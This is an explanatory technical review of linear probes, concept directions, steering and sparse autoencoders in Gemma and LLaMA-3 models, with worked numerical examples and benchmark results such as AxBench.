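# Linear probes and concept directions in Gemma and LLaMA-3: what they show about where semantic features are represented

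## What is a linear probe, and what does it mean for a concept to be a direction?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they carry information about some property of the input, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. The network stays frozen while the classifier learns one weight for each number in the activation. Together, these weights form a vector, which points in some direction in the space of activations. Researchers often take that direction to be the model's own representation of the concept. The main question about probes in Gemma and LLaMA-3, two families of language models whose weights Google and Meta have published, is how far this interpretation is justified.

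### From text to next-token scores

Gemma and LLaMA-3 are transformers. They first split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and look up a vector for each token in an embedding table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feedforward part, usually called the MLP, which processes each token separately. Each part adds its output to the token's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. Most probes use activations from the residual stream because it holds the accumulated result of all the layers so far.

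After the last layer, the model rescales the final token's activation and takes its dot product with each vector in the unembedding matrix, which has one vector per vocabulary token. Each dot product is a logit, the score of one possible next token. The softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes Pr(y | x) as proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final activation for the context x and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of the token y.

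This formula already makes directions look natural. Let the context be "He is the" and compare two continuations, "king" and "queen". In the ratio of their probabilities the softmax totals cancel, and Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write out what remains:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u_queen − u_king)

Here h is the final activation and u is an unembedding vector. The difference u_queen − u_king is a direction, and the relative probability the model assigns to the two words depends on h only through its dot product with that direction. This is only nearly exact for Gemma 2. The models' technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), describes a cap that replaces each final logit with 30·tanh(logit/30), so 10 becomes about 9.6 and 30 becomes about 22.8. The result follows from algebra, but it applies only to the last layer. Whether a concept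 is a direction at layer 12 has to be tested, usually with probes.

### What a probe reads

For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The dot product w·h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds the results. The bias b shifts the threshold, and the sigmoid converts the total into a probability. Training adjusts w and b so that the probabilities fit the labels on a set of examples as closely as possible.

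Suppose a probe is applied to the final full stop in "The soup was delicious." and "The soup was disgusting." The full stop has the same embedding in both sentences, so a probe on the embeddings could do no better than chance. Any difference at a later layer has arrived through attention. With invented numbers and a width of three instead of several thousand, the activation after some layer might be (2, 1, 0.5) for the first sentence and (−1, 1, 0.5) for the second, and training on many other sentences might have produced w = (1.5, −0.5, 0) and b = −0.5. The first sentence then scores 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88 that the text is positive. The second scores −1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −2.5, which gives a probability of 0.08. The score depends only on how far the activation lies along w, so two activations that differ only at right angles to w get the same probability.

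Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) followed this routine in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They ran Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on the prompts of 113 yes-or-no datasets and kept the activation of the last token. They then trained probes on up to 1,024 examples per dataset and tested them on other examples. One dataset labels athletes' names by whether the athlete plays basketball (yes for Jimmy Butler, no for Steve Balboni). The names don't include the sport, so a probe that succeeds must use something the model has added to them. That may not be knowledge of the athlete, because names are correlated with birth decade and family background, which are also correlated to some extent with sport.

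Tokens from the same text tend to have similar activations, so a random split can put near-copies in both the training and test data. To avoid this, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) splits its data by question. It probes the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as the model writes out its reasoning towards an answer, and no probe is tested on activations from a chain of reasoning it was trained on.

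### From word analogies to a hypothesis

The idea that meaning lies along directions is older than Gemma and LLaMA-3. In 2013 Mikolov, Yih and Zweig found that in the word vectors of a recurrent network, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed offset represented gender. Success on such analogies varied with the test. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one collection but under 30% in a larger one. A few years after Mikolov's paper, Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers on the layers of image networks. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, credit them with showing that features such as the presence of a cat become easier to extract linearly in deeper layers.

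The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" caught on after 2022, when Elhage and colleagues proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers with the phrase in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

Lewis Smith pointed out in 2024 that the claim that features are directions is ambiguous. It could mean that all the features a network uses are directions, or only that some are. The strong form has clear counterexamples. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a single direction can't represent. Lee and colleagues consider the weak form impossible to refute. If a concept turns out not to be a direction, a defender can always reply that it was not one of the features the claim covers.

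Saying that a concept "is a direction" can describe either how the model writes the concept into an activation or how a probe reads it out. Garg and colleagues use "linear representation" for the claim that the activation is a sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength in the text. "Linear accessibility" is the claim that a dot product with some probe vector recovers the strength. The vector that writes a feature need not be the one that reads it best. To add numbers to their example of "cat" and "happy", suppose the model writes cat as (1, 0) and happy as (1, 1). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 3 then has the activation (5, 3). Its dot product with the cat vector is 5, because the happy vector also contributes 3. The probe (1, −1) gives the correct 2, because it is orthogonal to the happy vector.

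Such leaks are hard to avoid if models hold more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, because the vectors cannot then all be at right angles to one another. Sparsity limits the resulting error. If any one text activates at most k features, then at most k leaks affect a reading, and the error stays within bounds as long as each leak is smaller than about 1/k of the error one can tolerate. Garg and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the number of linearly readable features can grow exponentially with the width of the layer. However, the necessary width grows roughly with the square of k, whereas reading them non-linearly would need a width only proportional to k.

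*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) uses geometry to arrive at much the same division. If all activations are rewritten in new coordinates, h′ = Ah, then a difference v between two activations becomes Av, while a probe w must become the inverse transpose of A times w to give the same readings. Both are lists of a few thousand numbers, but comparing them by angle assumes a way of measuring lengths and right angles that the hypothesis itself does not supply.

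### Decodable or used

A probe covers one half of the computation, the path from the text to the activation. The other half runs from the activation to the output. Lee and colleagues argue that the literature often runs the two together, and they define them separately:

- Representation formation: some linear readout Wh + b predicts the concept, on average over a stated distribution of inputs, with an error no larger than a stated tolerance. The concept is linearly decodable.
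- Representation use: given such a readout, a specified intervention on the activation produces the corresponding change in the model's output. The concept is causally used.

In the soup example, a probe that separates "delicious" from "disgusting" at the full stop shows that the model has formed a representation of the sentiment there. If someone alters the first sentence's activation so that the probe's output flips, but the model still writes about asking for a second helping, then the probe has found information that the model does not use at that point and for that purpose. This can happen because a classifier with thousands of weights can detect a trace that no later layer uses. A poor linear score does not show that the information is missing, either. White and colleagues (2021), cited in the survey, recovered syntactic structure more accurately with a non-linear probe than with comparable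 linear ones.

Lee and colleagues also want researchers to state the model, the location in the model, the concept and the data behind every claim, because the result can depend on any of them. The analogy tests showed this for data. Their best example for concepts is a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained linear probes to tell from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece, and got 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when they relabelled the same squares as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, which showed that the board was linearly decodable under the new labels.

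Location includes the token as well as the layer. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) uses the activation at the last token of the prompt, while *The cognitive companion* (2026) averages over the last ten tokens the model has generated. The theorems that Lee and colleagues review apply to the final layer, but most of the experiments they review find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. A claim also has to name the model, because a result for one model is weak evidence about another with different training data or a different architecture.

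This definition still depends on the researcher's choices. A concept may count as linearly represented if the researcher requires 80% accuracy but not if they require 95%. Whether the model counts as using the concept also depends on which intervention the researcher chooses.

### Adding, projecting out, interchanging

To test whether a model uses a concept direction, researchers change the activation while the model runs and then compare outputs. Here v is the concept direction, and v̂ is v scaled to length one. The last column shows the result of applying each operation to the activation of the "delicious" sentence, (2, 1, 0.5), with v = v̂ = (1, 0, 0).

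| Intervention | New activation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adding (steering) | h + αv | with α = −4: (−2, 1, 0.5) |
| Projecting out | h − (v̂·h)v̂ | (0, 1, 0.5) |
| Interchanging | h + (v̂·h_source − v̂·h)v̂ | with the "disgusting" sentence as source: (−1, 1, 0.5) |

Steering is the simplest of these and the easiest to misinterpret. If we score the steered activation with v itself, the score changes by exactly α‖v‖², as Lee and colleagues work out. Since this change is guaranteed, it proves nothing, and the evidence has to come from the model's output. The experimenter also chooses the multiplier α, and a large α can push the activation to values that ordinary text never produces. In the table, the steered activation has gone past that of the "disgusting" sentence.

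Projecting out, which has no multiplier, sets the component along v̂ to zero for every input, so "delicious" and "disgusting" end up with the same activation in the example. We then test whether the model's behaviour suffers. Interchanging replaces the component along v̂ with the value the model computed on another input, which keeps the component within its normal range. It also gives a sharper prediction, that the output should change to whatever the concept's value in the source input implies. Distributed alignment search (DAS) builds on interchanges. It learns a rotation of the activation space such that swapping a preset number of the rotated coordinates has the required effect on the output. DAS therefore derives the direction from the model's behaviour under intervention rather than from a probe.

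Success with one operation does not automatically confirm a claim about another. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Arditi and colleagues of how chat models refuse requests. Arditi's team computed one vector, added it to the activations at its original length, and separately scaled it to length one and projected it out. Both interventions worked, and the team reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both operations but object that the two experiments test different claims, because the effect of adding a vector depends on its length, while the effect of projecting it out depends only on the line along which it lies.

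### Why Gemma and LLaMA-3

These methods require access to a model's activations, so they can't be used on models that a company offers only through an interface. Gemma and Llama have open weights, and their smaller versions run on modest hardware. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* used a single Apple M5 Max chip for Gemma 3 4B.

Both families also have public collections of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network trained without labels to rebuild an activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Its encoder computes f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where the ReLU sets negative values to zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as W_dec f + b_dec. Each row of W_enc therefore works rather like an unlabelled probe, and each column of W_dec is a candidate concept direction. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues,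 2024) provides SAEs for every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for some layers of the 27B model. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, covering four positions in each of 32 layers with dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features. *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025) covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The Google DeepMind team says in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, though it still expects the tools to be useful to others.

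Work with probes often refers to a model's number of layers and its width, which is the number of entries in an activation and hence in w. The figures below come from *Gemma 2*, *Gemma* (2024) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Those for the two newest models come from the probe studies.

| Model | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B (first generation) | 18 | 2,048 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 2,304 |
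| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 3,584 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | 4,608 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 2,560 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42 | 2,560 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4,096 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 8,192 |

Gemma-2B and Gemma-2-2B are different models with easily confused names. Layer numbers can also differ by one between papers, because some researchers count the embedding output as a layer. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 27 layers for Gemma-2-2B for this reason.

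Researchers have begun to use newer models while continuing to work with older ones. Gemma 4 came out on 2 April 2026 (The Next Web, 2026), and *The cognitive companion* applied probes to its E4B version later that month. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* used Gemma 3 in August. But *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) still used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for its tests in October, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* probed Llama-3.1-8B in November. Probe studies of Llama 4 are hard to find.

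## How is a concept direction computed, and why do the methods give different directions?

Researchers compute concept directions in at least six ways, and two methods applied to the same activations can give directions more than 60 degrees apart. A made-up example with two coordinates instead of several thousand shows why.

Take a set of reviews, half of them positive and half negative. The second coordinate of the activation, x₂, tracks only the length of the review and has mean 0 and variance 1. The first mixes sentiment with length:

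x₁ = ±1 + 1.9·x₂ + e

The sign is plus for positive reviews and minus for negative ones, and e is noise with variance 0.39. Both x₂ and e are Gaussian. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so they differ by (2, 0). Within each class, x₁ has variance 1.9² + 0.39 = 4 and covariance 1.9 with x₂, so both classes have the covariance matrix Σ = [[4, 1.9], [1.9, 1]].

### Difference in means, LDA and logistic regression

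The difference in means is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it:

d = μ₊ − μ₋

The difference of means requires no training and doesn't account for how the examples scatter around their means. In the example, d = (2, 0), which points along the first axis. To classify reviews, we put a threshold halfway between the means, at x₁ = 0. Each mean is 1 away from the threshold and the standard deviation is 2, so about 69% of reviews fall on the correct side.

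Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for the scatter by multiplying d by the inverse of the covariance:

w = Σ⁻¹d

This direction maximises the variance between the classes relative to the variance within them. Here Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.39)·[[1, −1.9], [−1.9, 4]], which gives w = (5.13, −9.74), or (0.47, −0.88) when scaled to length one. It is 62 degrees from the difference in means. Up to scale, LDA computes x₁ − 1.9x₂, which subtracts the contribution of length and leaves ±1 + e. The means are still 2 apart, but the variance within each class drops from 4 to 0.39, which raises accuracy to about 95%. However, x₂ has 78% of the squared weight even though its average is the same in both classes.

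LDA assumes that both classes have the same covariance. If the classes are also Gaussian, no other classifier can beat it. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), an early study of true and false statements, uses the name "mass-mean probe" for both the plain difference in means and the LDA formula. It multiplies the difference by the inverse covariance when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Researchers have also used LDA to find directions for WordNet categories, such as animal, in Gemma's output layer.

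Logistic regression fits the sigmoid formula of the previous section by choosing w and b to minimise the average of −log p(correct label), usually with a penalty λ‖w‖² on large weights. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that logistic regression learns from every training activation, whereas the difference in means depends only on the class averages. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and unlimited data, logistic regression gives the same direction as LDA.

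Real probes are trained on limited data. An activation of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, and Kantamneni and colleagues trained on at most 1,024 examples per dataset. With more dimensions than examples, some plane will almost always separate the training set perfectly, whatever the labels are. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that, as the penalty shrinks, the logistic direction then approaches the one with the widest margin between the classes, which depends on the few examples nearest the boundary.

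LDA runs into trouble at the same point, because a covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse. One remedy, in *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025), shrinks the entries off the diagonal towards zero. Sadeghi and Becker instead add a constant λ to every diagonal entry:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹d

With a small λ, this direction is close to the LDA direction. As λ grows, the regularisation outweighs Σ and the direction approaches the difference in means. LDA and the difference in means are therefore the two ends of one family of methods.

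### Principal components of differences

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most, without using labels. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of concept directions in Gemma 2, includes a version called linear artificial tomography (LAT). LAT pairs activations at random, subtracts one from the other, scales each difference to length one and takes the first principal component of the scaled differences.

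The random order matters because PCA begins by subtracting the average. If the positive example always came first, this step would remove the difference that PCA is meant to find. But with random pairing, roughly half the pairs come from the same class and differ in everything except the concept.

LAT works if the concept is the largest source of variation, but in the example the largest source is length. Without the scaling step, PCA gives (0.93, 0.37), only 6 degrees from the direction in which length moves the activation. The table shows what each method does on the example.

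| Method | Direction | Angle from difference in means | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal component | (0.93, 0.37) | 22° | 66% |
| Difference in means | (1, 0) | 0° | 69% |
| LDA with λ = 2.5 | (0.88, −0.48) | 28° | 75% |
| LDA with λ = 1 | (0.72, −0.69) | 44° | 81% |
| LDA with λ = 0.1 | (0.50, −0.87) | 60° | 94% |
| LDA with λ = 0 | (0.47, −0.88) | 62° | 95% |

The difference in means lies between the LDA direction and the principal component. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains this ordering with a score for each direction v, R²(v)·V(v)^γ, where R² is the squared correlation between the label and the reading along v, and V is the variance of the activations along v. When γ = 0, the score depends only on R², and the LDA direction scores highest. When γ = 1, the difference in means, d, scores highest,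 because for two classes of equal size R²·V equals (v·d)²/4, which is largest when v points along d. When γ is very large, variance dominates the score, and the principal component scores highest.

In the example, λ = 0 classifies best because we know Σ exactly, but some penalty helps when Σ is estimated. Sadeghi and Becker tested probes for truthfulness and sentiment on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-3-12B-it and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. The probes worked best when λ was close to the average within-class variance per coordinate, which is 2.5 in the example.

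### Extraction weights and signal patterns

LDA puts most of its weight on x₂, which contains no sentiment, so its weights don't show where the sentiment is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned brain researchers against using weights to locate a signal in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. A surgeon who made this mistake could remove the wrong tissue. In their simplest case, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so it gives both sensors weights of the same size, even though the second records no brain signal.

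Haufe and colleagues call the weights that recover a signal an extraction filter. The vector that describes how the signal shows up across the channels is its activation pattern. Garg and colleagues' distinction between the vector that reads a feature and the vector that writes it is much the same idea. What Haufe's team adds is a way to get from one to the other. For a single filter w, the pattern is

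a ∝ Cov(x)·w

In the example, Σ·(1, −1.9) = (0.39, 0), which points along the first axis. (Cov(x) is the covariance of both classes together, but the extra term only adds a multiple of d.) For LDA, the conversion always returns the direction of the difference in means, which one could have computed directly, because multiplying by Σ undoes the multiplication by Σ⁻¹. With penalised or logistic probes, the result does not exactly match that direction. If the activations vary equally in all directions, filter and pattern coincide without conversion.

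Haufe's team also used physics as an independent check. For five components of the brain's resting alpha rhythm, they measured how well a single electrical source in the head could explain each component's pattern and filter. The patterns correlated with the best-fitting source at 0.96 to 0.98, and the filters at 0.27 to 0.56.

### Which one to use

The filter is better for detection because it subtracts other things that affect the score. But this advantage depends on the new texts having the same correlations as the training texts. If x₁ and x₂ keep their variances but become uncorrelated, the x₂ term in the LDA score x₁ − 1.9x₂ adds noise instead of cancelling it. LDA's accuracy then falls from 95% to 64%, while the accuracy of the difference in means stays at 69%.

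There is a good argument for steering with the pattern. Turning a negative review into a positive one of the same length moves the activation by (2, 0). Pushing along the LDA direction until the LDA score rises by the usual gap between the classes moves it by (0.43, −0.82) instead. The probe's score is then typical of a positive review, even though the push covers only 22% of the intended distance along x₁ and the rest of it makes the review look shorter.

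Fel and colleagues make a similar argument about removing a concept. If we project out the LDA direction, the class means are still 1.77 apart, and a new classifier is about 66% accurate. If we instead project out the difference in means, the class means coincide and no linear classifier can do better than chance.

However, the argument for steering only describes how activations change with the concept, while the effect of steering depends on what the later layers do with the activations. If those layers compute x₁ − 1.9x₂, moving the activations along the LDA direction changes the result more than twice as much as moving them the same distance along the difference in means. So finding out which direction steers better requires experiments.

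Sadeghi and Becker made the most direct comparison by steering their three models with the directions computed at 13 values of λ and with the difference in means itself. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the directions that steered best were closer to the difference in means than the directions that detected the concept best were. For truthfulness, the best probe direction moved the models towards the true answer 21–64% as much as the difference in means did.

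The results for sentiment were less clear-cut. The best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between the two had a 27–56% stronger effect. But the texts used to compute the direction differed from the steering prompts. When Sadeghi and Becker matched them, the gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The choice of texts therefore seems to explain most of the exception.

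Other studies have found similar results. Wu and colleagues report that on Gemma 2, the difference in means and a logistic probe detected concepts about equally well (both had an average AUROC of 0.94), but the difference in means scored 0.24 out of 2 for steering, while the probe scored 0.10. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) compared two candidate truth directions in the older LLaMA-7B and concluded that the one most correlated with truth might well not be causal. Even shifts of 20 standard deviations along random directions barely changed the model's behaviour, so a large shift isn't enough on its own.

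### Directions from a dictionary

Unlike the labelled methods, which find one direction per concept, a sparse autoencoder finds thousands at once without being given any concepts. Training minimises the squared error between the activation and the decoder's reconstruction of it, while keeping most feature strengths at zero. Some versions penalise the sum of the strengths, and TopK versions keep only the k largest. The method assumes that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, and using it for a particular concept also assumes that the concept is on the list.

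Each feature's encoder row works as a filter and its decoder column as a pattern. Fel and colleagues recommend the encoder row for detecting a concept and the decoder column for specifying what to change. The two are the same only if the dictionary's directions are all at right angles to each other, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions. In practice the encoder row, unlike the decoder column, tends to tilt away from features that often occur together with its own.

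Wu and colleagues first chose features by their automatically generated descriptions. Choosing them instead by how well they separated 144 labelled examples raised the average AUROC on Gemma 2 from 0.70 to 0.92, so some of the poor detection had come from bad descriptions rather than bad directions. The change did not improve steering.

### Directions trained on the output

If steering is the goal, one can also choose the direction by its effect on the output. A supervised steering vector starts from example responses that contain the concept. The method adds a vector w to the activation of every token, leaves the model's own weights alone, and adjusts w by gradient descent to maximise

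Σ_t log P(y_t | earlier tokens, with h replaced by h + w)

Here y_t is the t-th token of the example response. No negative examples are needed.

Rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1), which Wu and colleagues introduced, uses one vector for both detection and steering. At each token it computes a detection score, ReLU(h·w). It then adds w to the activations, multiplied by the average of the k highest scores in the text. Training raises the probability of the example responses, as before, and also penalises the scores of all tokens outside the top k. The vector therefore has to be both filter and pattern, which would force a compromise in the two-dimensional example. On Gemma 2, however, ReFT-r1 detected concepts about as well as the best methods and had an average steering score of 0.54, more than twice that of the difference in means. The plain supervised steering vector scored only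 0.03, so training on outputs does not guarantee good steering.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction from the interchanges described in the previous section. In its simplest form, it adjusts a single unit vector v until swapping the component along v gives the output that the source input implies. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) did this with Llama-2-7B, from the generation before LLaMA-3. They gave the model prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and calculated the expected decade from the probabilities of the ten digits. If the base is someone born in the 1920s and the source is someone born in the 1980s, the swap should move the prediction from 2 towards 8. Training minimised the squared error between the prediction and the source's decade. The resulting direction was 85 degrees from an ordinary least-squares probe for birth year, but only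 26 degrees from a probe with a well-chosen ridge penalty.

DAS needs a task in which the correct output after a swap is known, so it is easier to apply to birth years than to the tone of an essay. Emneby and colleagues cite a warning by Makelov and colleagues that an intervention can push activations to values that never occur naturally and so switch on pathways the model doesn't normally use. Interchanges can have this problem too, because the swapped component and the rest of the base activation may not occur together naturally.

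### Which texts, and which token

A method that learns from labels finds whatever separates the two sets of texts, which may include more than the concept. If the positive reviews in the example were one unit longer on average, the difference in means would be (3.9, 1) instead of (2, 0), which is 14 degrees closer to the length direction. Pairing each positive review with a negative one of the same length would remove this error. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its directions from 16 such contrast pairs. The two prompts in each pair set the same task, but one presents it as real use and the other as a test.

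Wu and colleagues' positive and negative examples are much less closely matched. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, with instructions to include the concept. The negative examples are Gemma's answers to separately sampled instructions, and all concepts share the same set. The direction can therefore also reflect differences in topic and in the two models' writing styles. A classifier that only counted words reached an average AUROC of 0.91 on this benchmark, which suggests that a good score doesn't require much of a semantic representation.

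The direction also depends on which token's activations are used. Many studies take the last token because attention can gather information from the whole text there. This usually works, but in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* the last-token probe for one of six models, Nemotron3-49B, performed near chance in all but the first few layers. The alternative is to average the activations over all tokens before computing the direction.

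Wu and colleagues give every token the label of its text, so even "the" counts as a positive example in an answer about the Golden Gate Bridge. If a tenth of the tokens carry the concept and the others look the same in both classes, the difference in means keeps its direction but shrinks to a tenth of its length, so sampling noise can change its direction more easily. A logistic probe has to fit contradictory labels for tokens that look alike.

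Max pooling scores a whole text by its highest token score. This suits a concept that appears in one place, such as a bridge the text mentions once. Truthfulness and sentiment depend on the text as a whole, and for these Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token's score separated the classes better than max pooling in all three of their models.

### Scale and extreme values

Activation sizes differ greatly between models. In the layers that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average within-class variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in LLaMA and 4,000–7,000 in Gemma, so a typical deviation is about 0.1 in LLaMA and 60–80 in Gemma. The same λ can therefore be a heavy penalty in LLaMA and almost none in Gemma, and a steering vector of fixed length can overwhelm LLaMA while hardly affecting Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker measured λ in units of the average variance and scaled each steering vector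 to the length of the activation, but they still had to use strengths ten times smaller in Gemma. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also scaled its steering vector, setting its length to 5% of the average activation's.

Rescaling the activations before computing a direction can change where it points, whereas scaling the direction to length one afterwards changes only its length. The extreme case is whitening, which gives the data equal variance in every direction. If we whiten with the within-class covariance, take the difference in means and convert the probe back to the original coordinates, we get exactly the LDA direction. Two papers that both report a "difference in means" may therefore have used different estimators if only one whitened its data.

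Massive activations, a few coordinates with enormous values, also complicate the computation of concept directions. Early layers write them mainly at the first token, which then serves as an attention sink, meaning that later tokens attend to it largely regardless of its content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that in the middle layers, the first principal component accounted for 97% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B, 78% in Gemma-2-2B and 70% in Gemma-2-9B. Leaving out the first token cut the figure for Llama to 3%.

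PCA on the full Llama data would mostly recover this axis, whatever concept the texts were about. Text length can also distort averages over tokens. If one coordinate is 1,000 at the first token and zero elsewhere, its average is 20 in texts of 50 tokens and 10 in texts of 100. If the positive texts are shorter, the difference in means then has a large entry at that coordinate that reflects only length.

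The dominant axis also affects sparse autoencoders, though less obviously. Many different sets of features can add up to this axis, so the set that training finds depends on its random starting point. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them, then checked whether the top 50 reappeared when they retrained the autoencoder. About 90% did in the two Gemma models but only 56% in Llama-3.1-8B, which was below the rate for all of Llama's features. Removing the axis before training and adding it back to the output afterwards made the top features in the affected models much more reproducible. Dropping the first token is simpler but doesn't work for every model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first component still held 99.7% of the variance.

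## How well do linear directions detect concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3?

A single direction is usually enough to detect the concepts tested in Gemma and LLaMA-3. On the AxBench benchmark, the best linear methods reach an average AUROC of about 0.94, which means they rank a text with the concept above a text without it about 94% of the time. It is less clear how much we can learn about the models from this, since counting words detects the concepts almost as well.

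### 500 concepts in each of four layers

Wu and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B (layers 10 and 20) and Gemma-2-9B (layers 20 and 31). For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the descriptions that language models wrote for Gemma Scope's SAE features. Two typical concepts are "biographical information about a person" and "terms related to root in mathematical contexts".

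For each concept, the methods could learn from 72 texts with the concept and 72 without it. The test set has about 72 other texts per concept, and some of those without the concept are deliberately hard to classify. To make these hard negatives, GPT-4o-mini picked an ambiguous word related to the concept and wrote a text that uses the word in another sense. If the concept were river banks, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money.

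The table gives the average AUROC over the 500 concepts.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
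| SAE feature chosen by labels | 0.917 | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.854 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 |
| SAE feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 |

The differences between the top three methods are not statistically significant. In the prompting method, a separate language model reads the text and rates the concept's presence as 0, 1 or 2. Having only three possible ratings produces many ties, which AUROC counts as half a success, so the score may understate how well that model recognises the concepts.

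The columns are hard to compare because each has its own list of concepts. The score for word counts, which don't use Gemma's activations, varies from 0.904 to 0.931 across columns, so a difference of 0.02 between two layers could come from the concepts alone.

Wu and colleagues also trained ReFT-r1 directions for the same concepts in the 2B and 9B models and fitted a linear map with an offset from one set to the other, leaving out the 500 test concepts. The mapped directions detected the test concepts about as well as directions trained in the target model, scoring 0.974 against 0.966 in the 9B model and 0.954 against 0.965 in the 2B model. They also finetuned Gemma-2-2B to predict a concept's direction from its description. For unseen concepts, the predicted directions scored 0.945 in the 2B model and 0.965 in the 9B model, without any example texts for those concepts. Concepts therefore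 seem to be arranged similarly in the two models, at least for detection.

### What an AUROC of 0.94 is worth

The word counts do well partly because the positive texts and the ordinary negatives differ in writing style and topic. For a programming concept, all the positive texts answer programming instructions, but 85% of the instructions behind the ordinary negatives are about other things. A direction that detects code in general would classify most of these texts correctly, even if the concept were as specific as error messages from file operations.

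Results from a much cruder method than a trained probe support this suspicion. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow (2026) sorted activations from ordinary text into clusters, adding each activation to the nearest cluster if it was close enough and otherwise starting a new one. For each AxBench concept, Rumbelow then picked the cluster whose average direction best separated the 144 training texts. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, a set of 5,796 clusters reached an AUROC of 0.937, only 0.009 below the difference in means.

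With only 226 clusters for 500 concepts, the score was still 0.889. At least 275 concepts must have shared their detector with another concept, so a fairly good AxBench score doesn't require a direction specific to the concept.

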